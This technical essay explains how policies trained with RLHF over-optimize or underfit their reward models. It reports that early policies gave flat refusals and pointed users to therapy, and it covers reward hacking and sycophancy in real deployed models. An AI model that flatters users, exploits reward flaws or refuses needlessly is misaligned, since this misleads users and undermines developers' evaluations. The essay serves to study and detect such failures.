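The shortfall grows from 1.25 to 2.29, but the true gain also grows because the ratio of variances is the same at every score.

In the split-half test, let B's score be X plus independent noise with the same variance as A's. B's noise averages zero on the responses A picks, so B's average score for them equals their true quality, 1.25 for best-of-16 and 2.29 for best-of-1000. The gap between A's and B's scores widens with every additional draw, even though each draw also raises average true quality. A widening gap is therefore not enough reason to stop, and the decision should depend on B's own curve.

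The argument depends on how the noise is distributed. A reward model could be perfect except for a glitch that adds 100 points to one response in a thousand, regardless of quality. Best-of-10 would rarely include a glitched response, and true quality would rise by 1.52. With best-of-100, it would rise by 2.27. Best-of-1000 would usually include at least one glitched response and select it, so the gain would drop to 1.37, even though the noise is independent of quality.

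With still more draws, the selection contains many glitched responses, and the reward model picks the best of them. Best-of-10,000 gains 1.50 and best-of-100,000 about 2.5. This second rise contradicts the theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) that the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too general in covering any bounded true reward, because capping quality at ten standard deviations would not change the numbers in this example. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if expected quality, as a function of the proxy score, changes direction no more than once. This may well be the usual case, which would explain why experiments so often show a single peak.

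If the glitches varied in size without limit, there would be no second rise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The response with the highest proxy score is then almost always the one with the largest error, and its quality is only average. As selection gets stricter, the true gain shrinks back to zero. A KL penalty gives little protection, because a policy can reach an enormous average reward by very occasionally producing a response that the proxy vastly overrates, which barely increases the KL divergence. If the errors are instead independent and light-tailed, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

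Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that wrote the best of these sequences 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the initial policy and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the declines seen in practice, at least for reward models like these. The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of quality looks weaker, because the errors usually depend on features related to quality, such as length or confidence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

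### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, supplies the rule for comparisons that was missing in 2022. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest distance in nats that the policy may move, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. The proof uses a very simple model with a large pool of possible responses, each of which has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. The initial policy chooses among the relevant responses without regard to reward, and the trained policy may use the results of the M comparisons.

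The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. If a distribution moves by K nats, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Let f be t times the chosen response's reward above the mean, for any positive number t. Under the initial policy that reward is normally distributed, so the logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

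and the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2K). Bai and colleagues had guessed in 2022 that the straight line in their plots might be an upper bound on reward. Within this idealised model, a bound of that form is now a theorem.

M limits the policy's expected reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. At best, the policy always finds the best of about 2pM responses, and the highest of m independent normal draws averages at most σ√(2 ln m). The exact bound is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

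The proof that a policy can come close to these limits uses about √(2M) responses. Comparing every pair uses up the M comparisons and ranks all the responses. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and takes the highest-ranked. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the policy's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when M and K are large. The gain grows at the same rate when raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking the better response.

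Suppose that p is 1% and σ is 1. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is 8.7. If K is 4 nats, the KL budget limits the gain to 2.8, and adding comparisons won't raise that limit. If K is 20, the amount of data limits the gain to 4.2, however hard the developer optimizes. Doubling the comparisons to 600,000 would raise this data limit by only 4%. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it only from 2.3 to 4.2.

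The experiments resemble Gao and colleagues' with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, trained each proxy for a single pass, and tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every value of M they found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, they then fitted the peak gains with four curves:

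| Peak gain grows with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The fit to √(log M) was nearly as good with the larger proxies (0.970 to 0.989) and a little looser (0.947 to 0.963) when a third of the labels were randomly changed. It also held when, instead of using best-of-n, the researchers reweighted the 8,192 responses to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

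These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(log M) from log M much less well, because the two have almost the same shape over this range. In statistical tests with clean labels, √(log M) fitted better for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The case for √(log M) therefore rests partly on the theory.

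The peak moved when the researchers changed only the amount of data, so part of what Gao and colleagues measured is a finite-sample effect, which more comparisons of the same kind would reduce. But the effect shrinks very slowly, and the law describes the height of the peak without explaining the fall that follows it. In the proof, the proxy score is each response's expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy doesn't overestimate the true reward on average, so raising K past the useful limit would leave the gain flat. The decline in real runs must come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal, whether because they overfit their sample or because they extrapolate badly.

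The paper recommends setting K near the logarithm of pM. That advice suits methods that use KL efficiently, but a PPO run like those of 2022 may need many times as many nats to reach the same gain. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts either, so the formula can't replace measuring where the second reward model's score starts to fall.

Several of the model's idealisations are severe. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair except through the ranking, whereas a real reward model learns patterns that apply to text it has never seen. The fraction p is a crude substitute for that ability. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs before seeing any results. True rewards in the experiments weren't normally distributed, though the fit was still good. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so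 600 comparisons covered 2 prompts and 300,000 covered 1,000. The benefit may have come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The experiments used no human raters or reinforcement learning, and their policies never moved much more than 8 nats from the initial policy.

A developer can look for the same effect in a real run by training two versions of reward model A, one on its full half of the comparisons and one on a tenth of that half, and optimizing a policy against each. If B's curve peaks noticeably higher for the policy optimized against the full-data version, a shortage of comparisons is part of the problem. With p at 1%, the law predicts that increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the limit by about 20%.

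## Testing against human judgment and real use

The split-half test can't detect errors that both reward models share. Dividing the comparisons differently won't help, because every part of the data contains the same errors. They show up only when people judge the responses, where they appear as the shared-error gap, I₃ − I₄.

### How two reward models come to share an error

Suppose two reward models, A and B, each give a response a score that is the sum of its true quality, an error that both models share, and an error specific to that model. These three parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. A developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one that model A scores highest.

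| Measured by | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Reward model A | 3.06 |
| Reward model B | 2.04 |
| People | 1.02 |

Each of the three parts contributes 1.02 to A's gain. Two of them also raise B's score, but only one is useful to people. If the shared part had been genuine quality instead, neither reward model's scores would have changed, but people would have seen a gain of 2.04. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for any number of judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any quantity to true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

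Adding reward models helps less when their errors are correlated. If the average correlation is ρ, averaging J models is as good as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so averaging ten reward models is as good as averaging about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is better than two independent ones.

Two reward models trained on separate halves of the data can share errors that come from the raters. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Both halves of the data contain that preference, so both reward models can learn to reward dead links.

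The instructions given to workers can also cause problems. To collect data on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two responses. The conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, and the data contained little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. A flat refusal was probably enough to get a high score. Many early policies recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

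A third source is the language model that both reward models start from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more often when they had the same developer or architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known link between them, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These models were answering questions rather than scoring responses, but the result suggests that a strong judge from another company may not be independent.

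Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without human labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its complement. If two models both accept a claim and its complement, they must share at least one error. This gives a minimum for shared error, which was above zero for most pairs of models. But the method can't detect errors that don't lead to contradictions, and a preference for long or flattering responses may not lead to any.

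### Comparing checkpoints with fresh raters

The direct test is to collect new human comparisons. The developer picks a few checkpoints and has them and the initial policy answer the same new prompts. The developer then shows raters each checkpoint's response paired with the initial policy's, in random order and unlabeled. The raters should not have supplied any of the training comparisons, and both reward models should score the same pairs.

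A policy's win rate depends on how undecided raters are counted. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the trained policy wins 43, loses 27 and leaves the rater unsure in 30. Dropping the unsure cases gives a win rate of 61%, and counting each as half a win gives 58%. Bai and colleagues dropped unsure cases both when training their reward models and when testing their policies, which at least keeps the two consistent.

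Their crowdworkers talked to two models at once. At each turn both models wrote a response, the worker chose one, and the conversation continued from there. Bai and colleagues turned these choices into Elo scores for checkpoints throughout a run, and compared them with three predictions from the reward model:

| Measurement | Conversations | Basis for the Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | Held-out prompts | Reward model's average score |
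| Second prediction | Crowdworkers' own | Reward model's average score |
| Third prediction | Crowdworkers' own | Reward model's choice in each pair |
| Human result | Crowdworkers' own | Crowdworkers' choice in each pair |

The crowdworkers did judge that the policy had improved, but the first prediction, mentioned in the second section, was much too high, partly because the held-out and live conversations differed. On held-out prompts, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the live test the models being compared had written all the earlier turns too. Replacing average scores with choices made little difference, so the remaining discrepancy came at least partly from the reward model and the workers disagreeing about which responses were better, not just from exaggerated scores.

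The test used only the reward model used to train the policy, so the remaining discrepancy combines the reward-sample gap with the shared-error gap. Scoring the same pairs with a second reward model would separate the two gaps.

Detecting a difference between two checkpoints can take far fewer human judgments if raters compare them directly instead of comparing each with the initial policy. Suppose people prefer an early checkpoint to the initial policy 66% of the time and a later one 62% of the time. Detecting this drop with 80% probability through comparisons with the initial policy takes about 2,260 judgments per checkpoint, or 4,520 in total. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the early checkpoint will win 54% of direct comparisons with the later one. At that rate, about 1,050 judgments in total are enough.

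Ordinary raters may still miss errors that take time or expertise to find. In one of Bai and colleagues' test cases, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The assistant says it doesn't know in one response and gives a detailed explanation with the wrong number of electors in the other. The reward model scored the second response much higher. Its three most confident mistakes on that test set all followed this pattern. Experts who check the facts before choosing can catch such errors, so a developer should send them a sample of the responses that the reward model scores highest.

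### Flattery and short-term approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not report results for each change separately, so the ratings probably contributed, but this is unproven.

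The update had generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in A/B tests with a small number of users. But the A/B metrics included thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the new reward had trained the model to increase, so good A/B results were weak evidence of real improvement. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because users seemed to like it.

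If human judgment means users' immediate reactions, I₄ was high and all three gaps may have been small. The experts' judgment seems a better standard, because users' reactions to single responses omit much of what matters to them. By that standard, this was a shared-error gap, and the A/B tests missed it because they had the same bias as the reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

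A test for a specific behaviour can catch what general ratings miss. In Anthropic's sycophancy test, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for instance that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The score is the share of cases where the model agrees with the suggestion. It makes sense to ask each question without the suggestion as well, because a model that doesn't know the answer may get it wrong anyway. Running the test on every saved checkpoint would show when in training the behaviour appeared.

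xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, having trained it with reasoning models as reward models to improve qualities such as style, personality and helpfulness. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that in blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred preliminary builds of the model to the previous model 64.78% of the time. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists sycophancy rates of 19% and 23% for the model's two modes, compared with 7% for Grok 4.

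The card's text mentions only that training against sycophancy reduced it, which may be true if other parts of the training raised it by more. The figures show that a model can clearly win blind human comparisons while showing much more of a behaviour that its developer was trying to reduce. They don't prove that users preferred the sycophantic responses, or that the reward models favoured them.

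### Length and leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place there in April 2025. LMArena, which runs the site, then said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to optimize for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It dropped to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting.

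The version that Meta released to the public ranked below several older models. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a social media post that puts it in 32nd place. The fall from second to fifth is better evidence of overfitting, since it concerns one model and suggests that style accounted for part of its success. The fall from second to 32nd doesn't measure overfitting because it compares two different models.

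The Arena votes were new, blind and human, but they didn't protect against this because Meta had optimized the model for such votes. We can't tell how much each of the three gaps contributed to the effect without knowing what reward Meta used. If its reward models were trained on the judgments of people who also preferred long, lively responses, the models' scores would all have matched the voters' preferences.

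A developer can adjust its own comparisons for length by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of a win = difference in quality + γ × difference in length

Suppose γ, estimated from many comparisons, is 0.15 per 100 words, and the trained policy's responses are 200 words longer than the initial policy's. A 62% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.49. Subtracting 0.30 for length leaves 0.19, or a win rate of 55%. This correction may be too large, because some of the extra words may give people information they want. A cleaner test is to have an editor shorten the long responses without removing any content and repeat the comparison.

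Leaderboard scores can also be too high when a developer tests several variants of a model and reports only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If 27 equally good variants each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

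In another experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

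Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The evidence for that is mixed. Learning to answer open-ended questions shouldn't be expected to improve a multiple-choice score, so the flat MMLU results don't show that the gain would vanish with other users. On the other hand, Arena prompts are a peculiar sample. In one set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. Prompts also recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappearing word for word the next month, so some of the benefit of Arena data may come from having seen the questions. A better test would use open-ended prompts from a different group of users. (The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning either.)

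### A fault that no single comparison reveals

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins to a specific reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. Much of this came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

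To find the cause, OpenAI compared the rewards given during reinforcement learning to responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. It applied only to Nerdy training, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without that personality. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own responses may have spread the habit further. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, also had the habit.

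User complaints and employee reports led to the discovery, rather than a drop in any evaluation. Human comparisons might not have helped, because a playful mention of a goblin is harmless in a single response, and a rater might even like it. The problem is repetition across responses, which a rater can't notice from a single pair. So a developer also needs to compare whole sets of responses, for instance by counting which words and phrases have become much more common than in the initial policy's responses. The case is clear evidence of a faulty reward, but it can't be assigned to the reward-sample gap or the shared-error gap because OpenAI doesn't report whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons.

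### Evidence beyond ratings

These cases support the objection that human ratings are only a proxy. Lambert says RLHF relies on the assumption that labelers' choices in a controlled setting reflect what later users want. If that assumption fails, using raters' judgments in place of a reward model's scores may just replace one proxy with another.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves a version of this objection. Two worlds can look identical to the learner even though whatever succeeds in one fails in the other. Any policy's success rates in the two worlds then add up to at most 100%, so it succeeds at most half the time in at least one of them. The learner can find out which world it is in by checking real outcomes, but not by collecting more proxy data.

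It may be enough to check a few. Wang trained a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that had an exploitable flaw, and accuracy fell from 82% to 32%. When Wang checked 5% of the responses and used them to correct the reward, accuracy reached 98%, as high as with every response checked. The standard form of this correction gives each unchecked response its predicted score, m. A checked response with true outcome Y gets

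m + (Y − m) / 0.05

Suppose the reward model scores a wrong answer 0.9 when the correct reward is 0. The answer receives 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.9 − 18 = −17.1 in the other 5%, which averages to 0. Exploiting this error therefore does not raise the policy's average reward.

A program can check answers to arithmetic problems, but the outcome of advice may take weeks to appear and may depend on many other things. Outcomes are also noisy, and Afrin and Shihab show that if a developer measures several reward models' errors against a single noisy standard, the noise looks like an error that all the models share. In the earlier example, the shared error has a variance of 1, but it would appear to be 3 if measured against ratings with a noise variance of 2. To recover the correct value, the developer can use two standards with independent errors, measure reward model A against one and B against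 the other, and take the covariance of the two measured errors. Two raters with the same bias wouldn't have independent errors, so it is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an automatic check and a human judgment.

For a chatbot, the best evidence would come from randomly assigning users to the old or new policy and following up later. The follow-up would check whether the code still worked in the user's project, whether the links were valid and the factual claims correct, and whether the user still thought the advice was good a month later. Frequent use is weaker evidence, because flattery may bring people back, and OpenAI's A/B tests already included usage patterns. Lambert notes that developers may also start training on implicit feedback, such as a user asking for a new response or closing the tab. Once a signal is part of the reward, it is no longer an independent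 test of the policy, so a developer should keep at least one measure of later use out of training.

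## Recognising underfitting

A reward curve may stop rising because the run is finished, stuck or broken. In a finished run, the policy has learned what it can from the reward. In a stuck run, better responses would score higher, but training no longer moves the policy towards them. In a broken run, a fault such as a short length limit prevents good responses from getting the scores they should. The training reward is flat in all three cases, so it can't show which one applies.

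### Two tests of what the reward still supports

The first test is to train a little longer from the last checkpoint and score the new responses with the second reward model. If the score rises by more than the sampling error, the policy was probably underfit. This test works well for a run that ended because the budget ran out, but badly for a stuck run, where more of the same training changes nothing.

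The second test requires no training. For each held-out prompt, the developer draws 16 responses from the initial policy and keeps the one that the training reward model scores highest. An independent judge, either the second reward model or people, then compares it with a single response from the trained policy. Lambert notes that this method, called best-of-n sampling, is a common baseline for RLHF. Best-of-16 moves about 1.8 nats from the initial policy, while a reinforcement learning run may move tens of nats. If the best-of-16 responses still win more than half the comparisons, training has not achieved all the improvement that the reward model can support.

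Best-of-16 is a strong baseline for its small KL divergence from the initial policy. When the training reward model is the judge and there are no ties, it beats a random response from the initial policy 16 times in 17, or 94.12% of the time. The best possible policy with the same KL divergence would win 94.13% of the time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also finds best-of-n close to optimal in its examples. It includes a case where the usual formula overstates the KL divergence, because with only two equally likely responses the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn.

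Best-of-16 sampling can beat an overtrained policy too, so the developer also needs to know which response the training reward model prefers.

| Training reward model prefers | Independent judge prefers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | Best-of-16 | The policy is underfit |
| Trained policy | Best-of-16 | The policy is over-optimized, and an earlier checkpoint may be better |
| Trained policy | Trained policy | No sign of underfitting, though more training may still help |

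To detect a 55% win rate for best-of-16 with 80% probability, the developer needs about 780 prompts. A win also doesn't prove that the trained policy could do better. Best-of-16 uses the reward model on every new prompt, while the policy responds without it, and a very small adapter may lack the capacity to learn what it would need.

With a verifiable reward, the test works only for problems that are hard to guess, because sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 99% of the time.

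### Faults that look like a plateau

Checking for faults takes less work than either test, so it makes sense to do it first. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The first version limited responses to 256 tokens, which cut off every one. The checker never received a complete answer, so no change to the algorithm could have helped. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

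Verma suggests checking three things before changing the algorithm: whether responses finish, whether the program finds the answer in the text, and whether scores within a group differ. The second check also matters for evaluation. One of Verma's evaluations allowed 512 tokens, which the model used up on reasoning before it reached its answer. The program then picked an intermediate number out of the text, which made the trained model look broken. After Verma corrected the evaluation, the trained model scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the initial model, a difference well within the sampling error on 200 problems.

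A token limit can hide real gains by truncating some responses, because training often makes responses longer. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a limit of 4,352 tokens cut off 1.3% to 10.3% of the main-test responses from policies trained with the group-relative method, and at most 3.3% of those from policies trained on a filtered set of successful responses. The checker marked truncated responses wrong. The group-relative policies still scored 6 to 8 points higher when every truncated response from the filtered-data policies was counted as correct. On problems from a different distribution, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of the group-relative policies' responses, so the paper draws no conclusion from those scores.

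Truncation can also damage the training itself. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) found that runs with batches of 768 responses typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses were truncated, and did not recover without intervention. In the paper's stable runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the truncated share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

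### Groups in which every response gets the same score

Under the group-relative method, the policy learns nothing from a group of responses if they all succeed or all fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens in a group of N responses with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Success rate | Unanimous groups of 8 | Unanimous groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | about 0% |
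| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 53% |

*Learning on the Job* (2025) points out that the training signal is strongest at a success rate of 50%, because right-or-wrong scores vary most there. Training pushes success rates on easy problems towards 100%, while those on the hardest problems stay near zero, so fewer problems remain useful for training.

The share of unanimous groups is therefore worth logging, but it can't by itself distinguish a finished run from a stuck one. If a policy solves every problem 95% of the time, two-thirds of its groups of eight will be unanimous, even though Verma describes a finished run as one whose groups still vary while the average is near its maximum. The developer has to count the groups that all succeed and the groups that all fail separately, as Verma also recommends. A run with a high share of failures may still be learning. Verma nearly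 stopped a run on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps had zero reward and zero loss, although the policy was learning steadily from the other 30%.

A developer can do this count before training. *The Halt Vector* (2026) describes a project to reward a model for reaching correct answers with less reasoning. The researchers scored eight stored responses per problem under each candidate reward. They counted a problem as dead if all eight scores were equal, and as useful if at least two correct responses differed in length.

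In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how many useful groups a run needs. They used a puzzle where a key usually opens a chest, but if it fails twice, the better choice is to try another tool. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games so they could control how often a model switched tools before reinforcement learning began. Of the 210 reinforcement learning runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between.

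The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, calculated from the initial policy. Runs had a 10% chance of learning when this number was about 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80. The number of successful responses was a weaker predictor, because a second success in the same group adds little. Suppose that switching helps on 5% of problems, and that the initial policy switches successfully on 1% of its attempts at those problems. Then 102,400 responses yield about 51 successes at any group size, but these fall in about 50 groups when the group size is 4 and only about 18 when it is 256.

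When successes are this rare, a stuck run may be too short. At one level of rarity, no runs with the standard budget learned to switch, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times the budget. Below the threshold, training reduced the initial policy's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. One long run succeeded for 9 of 10 seeds, but splitting the same budget into eight fresh starts succeeded for only 3.

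These results qualify Verma's conclusion that an early run, which earned a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps, could not have learned the task even in principle. That conclusion would follow if the success rate were zero, but a long run of failures shows only that the rate is low. After 10,000 failures in a row, the rate is probably below 0.03%. That might still be enough to learn from with much more compute, though training on easier problems would usually take less.

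Repeating problems, which can cause overfitting, may also fix this kind of underfitting. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to all 10, and other measurements showed that the policies also improved on new problems. However, the threshold of 35 groups is specific to this puzzle, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

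### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, but the differences may be too small for the policy to learn much from. In the earlier example of a policy gradient, two responses had scores of 1 and 2. If the scores are 1.00 and 1.01 instead, the average push towards the better response is a hundred times smaller. The reward model still ranks the two correctly, so its accuracy is perfect.

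*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a general version of this. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the responses that a policy writes to the same prompt. The time it takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the proxy reward. The gradient shrinks with the variance, and so do the higher derivatives, which prevents the gradient from recovering quickly.

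Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may score one excellent response far above the rest, but if the policy almost never generates that response, the variance is low and learning is slow. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another.

The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. A sixth proxy ranked every pair as the gold model did, but its scores were closer together. All the rewards were on a common scale.

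| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the initial policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold reward model with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy even beat training on the gold reward, but with longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Across the six proxies, the gain in true quality after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't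 mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and the squeezed one was an artificial extreme.

A developer can measure reward variance before training by scoring several of the initial policy's responses to each prompt. Low variance is harder to fix than to measure. Multiplying the rewards, or dividing them by the group's standard deviation, makes the updates larger but also magnifies errors in the scores. Training the reward model on comparisons between the policy's own responses is probably a better remedy, since the proxy reward models trained on more of these comparisons had both higher variance and higher accuracy on those responses.

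### A strict penalty or a short run

A strong KL penalty can stop a policy while the reward model still sees large differences between its responses. At the optimum of the penalised objective, every response to a prompt has the same value of

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

In the first section's example with β = 1, the optimal policy writes response A 73% of the time. A's reward of 1.5 minus its penalty of 0.38 is 1.12, and B's reward of 0.5 plus 0.62 is also 1.12. So if rewards vary widely within groups but the penalised rewards are nearly equal, the penalty is holding the policy in place. If the penalised rewards still vary, the run hasn't converged, and the cause may be too few steps or a low learning rate. A weaker penalty will always let the proxy reward rise, so the developer should lower β and watch the second reward model's score. (The earlier law relating gains to the number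 of comparisons and the KL budget gives a rough idea of whether a larger budget could help.)

For a run that is merely short, a fitted curve can forecast what more training would bring. Khatri and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and measured the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. They fitted

R(c) = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (h/c)ˢ)

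where c is the computation used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate, L is the ceiling, h is the computation that brings half the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. In their largest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceiling was 0.645, with h = 10,909 and s = 1.70. With those values, the policy had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000.

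The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data and 0.74 when the fit left out more of the early training. Even with the better curve, the ceiling varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs. If the total gain were 0.3, the 7% remaining after 50,000 hours would also be about 0.02, so the forecast couldn't distinguish a finished run from a nearly finished one.

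Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show that a curve that levels off can fit the data well without proving that there is a ceiling. They took the first 200 steps of two runs and fitted each with two curves, one that levels off and one that rises steadily with the logarithm of computation. Both curves fitted very well. When they extended the runs to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics followed the rising curve more closely, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

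A fitted ceiling is also a limit of the training recipe, not of the reward. In one of Khatri and colleagues' early recipes, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A policy at the lower ceiling would have looked fully trained but been underfit, because the same reward and problems supported a better result. With a learned reward, the developer should fit the curve to the second reward model's scores or to human judgments. Neither of these curve shapes can turn downwards, so they can't forecast over-optimization.

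### A run that was over-optimized and underfit

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found both overfitting and underfitting in a single run. They scored a 52-billion-parameter policy on held-out prompts throughout training, separating requests for help from attempts to provoke harmful responses. They compared these scores with the reward model's scores for the responses in its comparison data. On the provocative prompts, the policy's score reached the upper tail of the comparison-data scores, where the reward model had seen few examples. On requests for help, the policy's score was still well within their range. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy was over-optimized on harmlessness and probably under-optimized on helpfulness.

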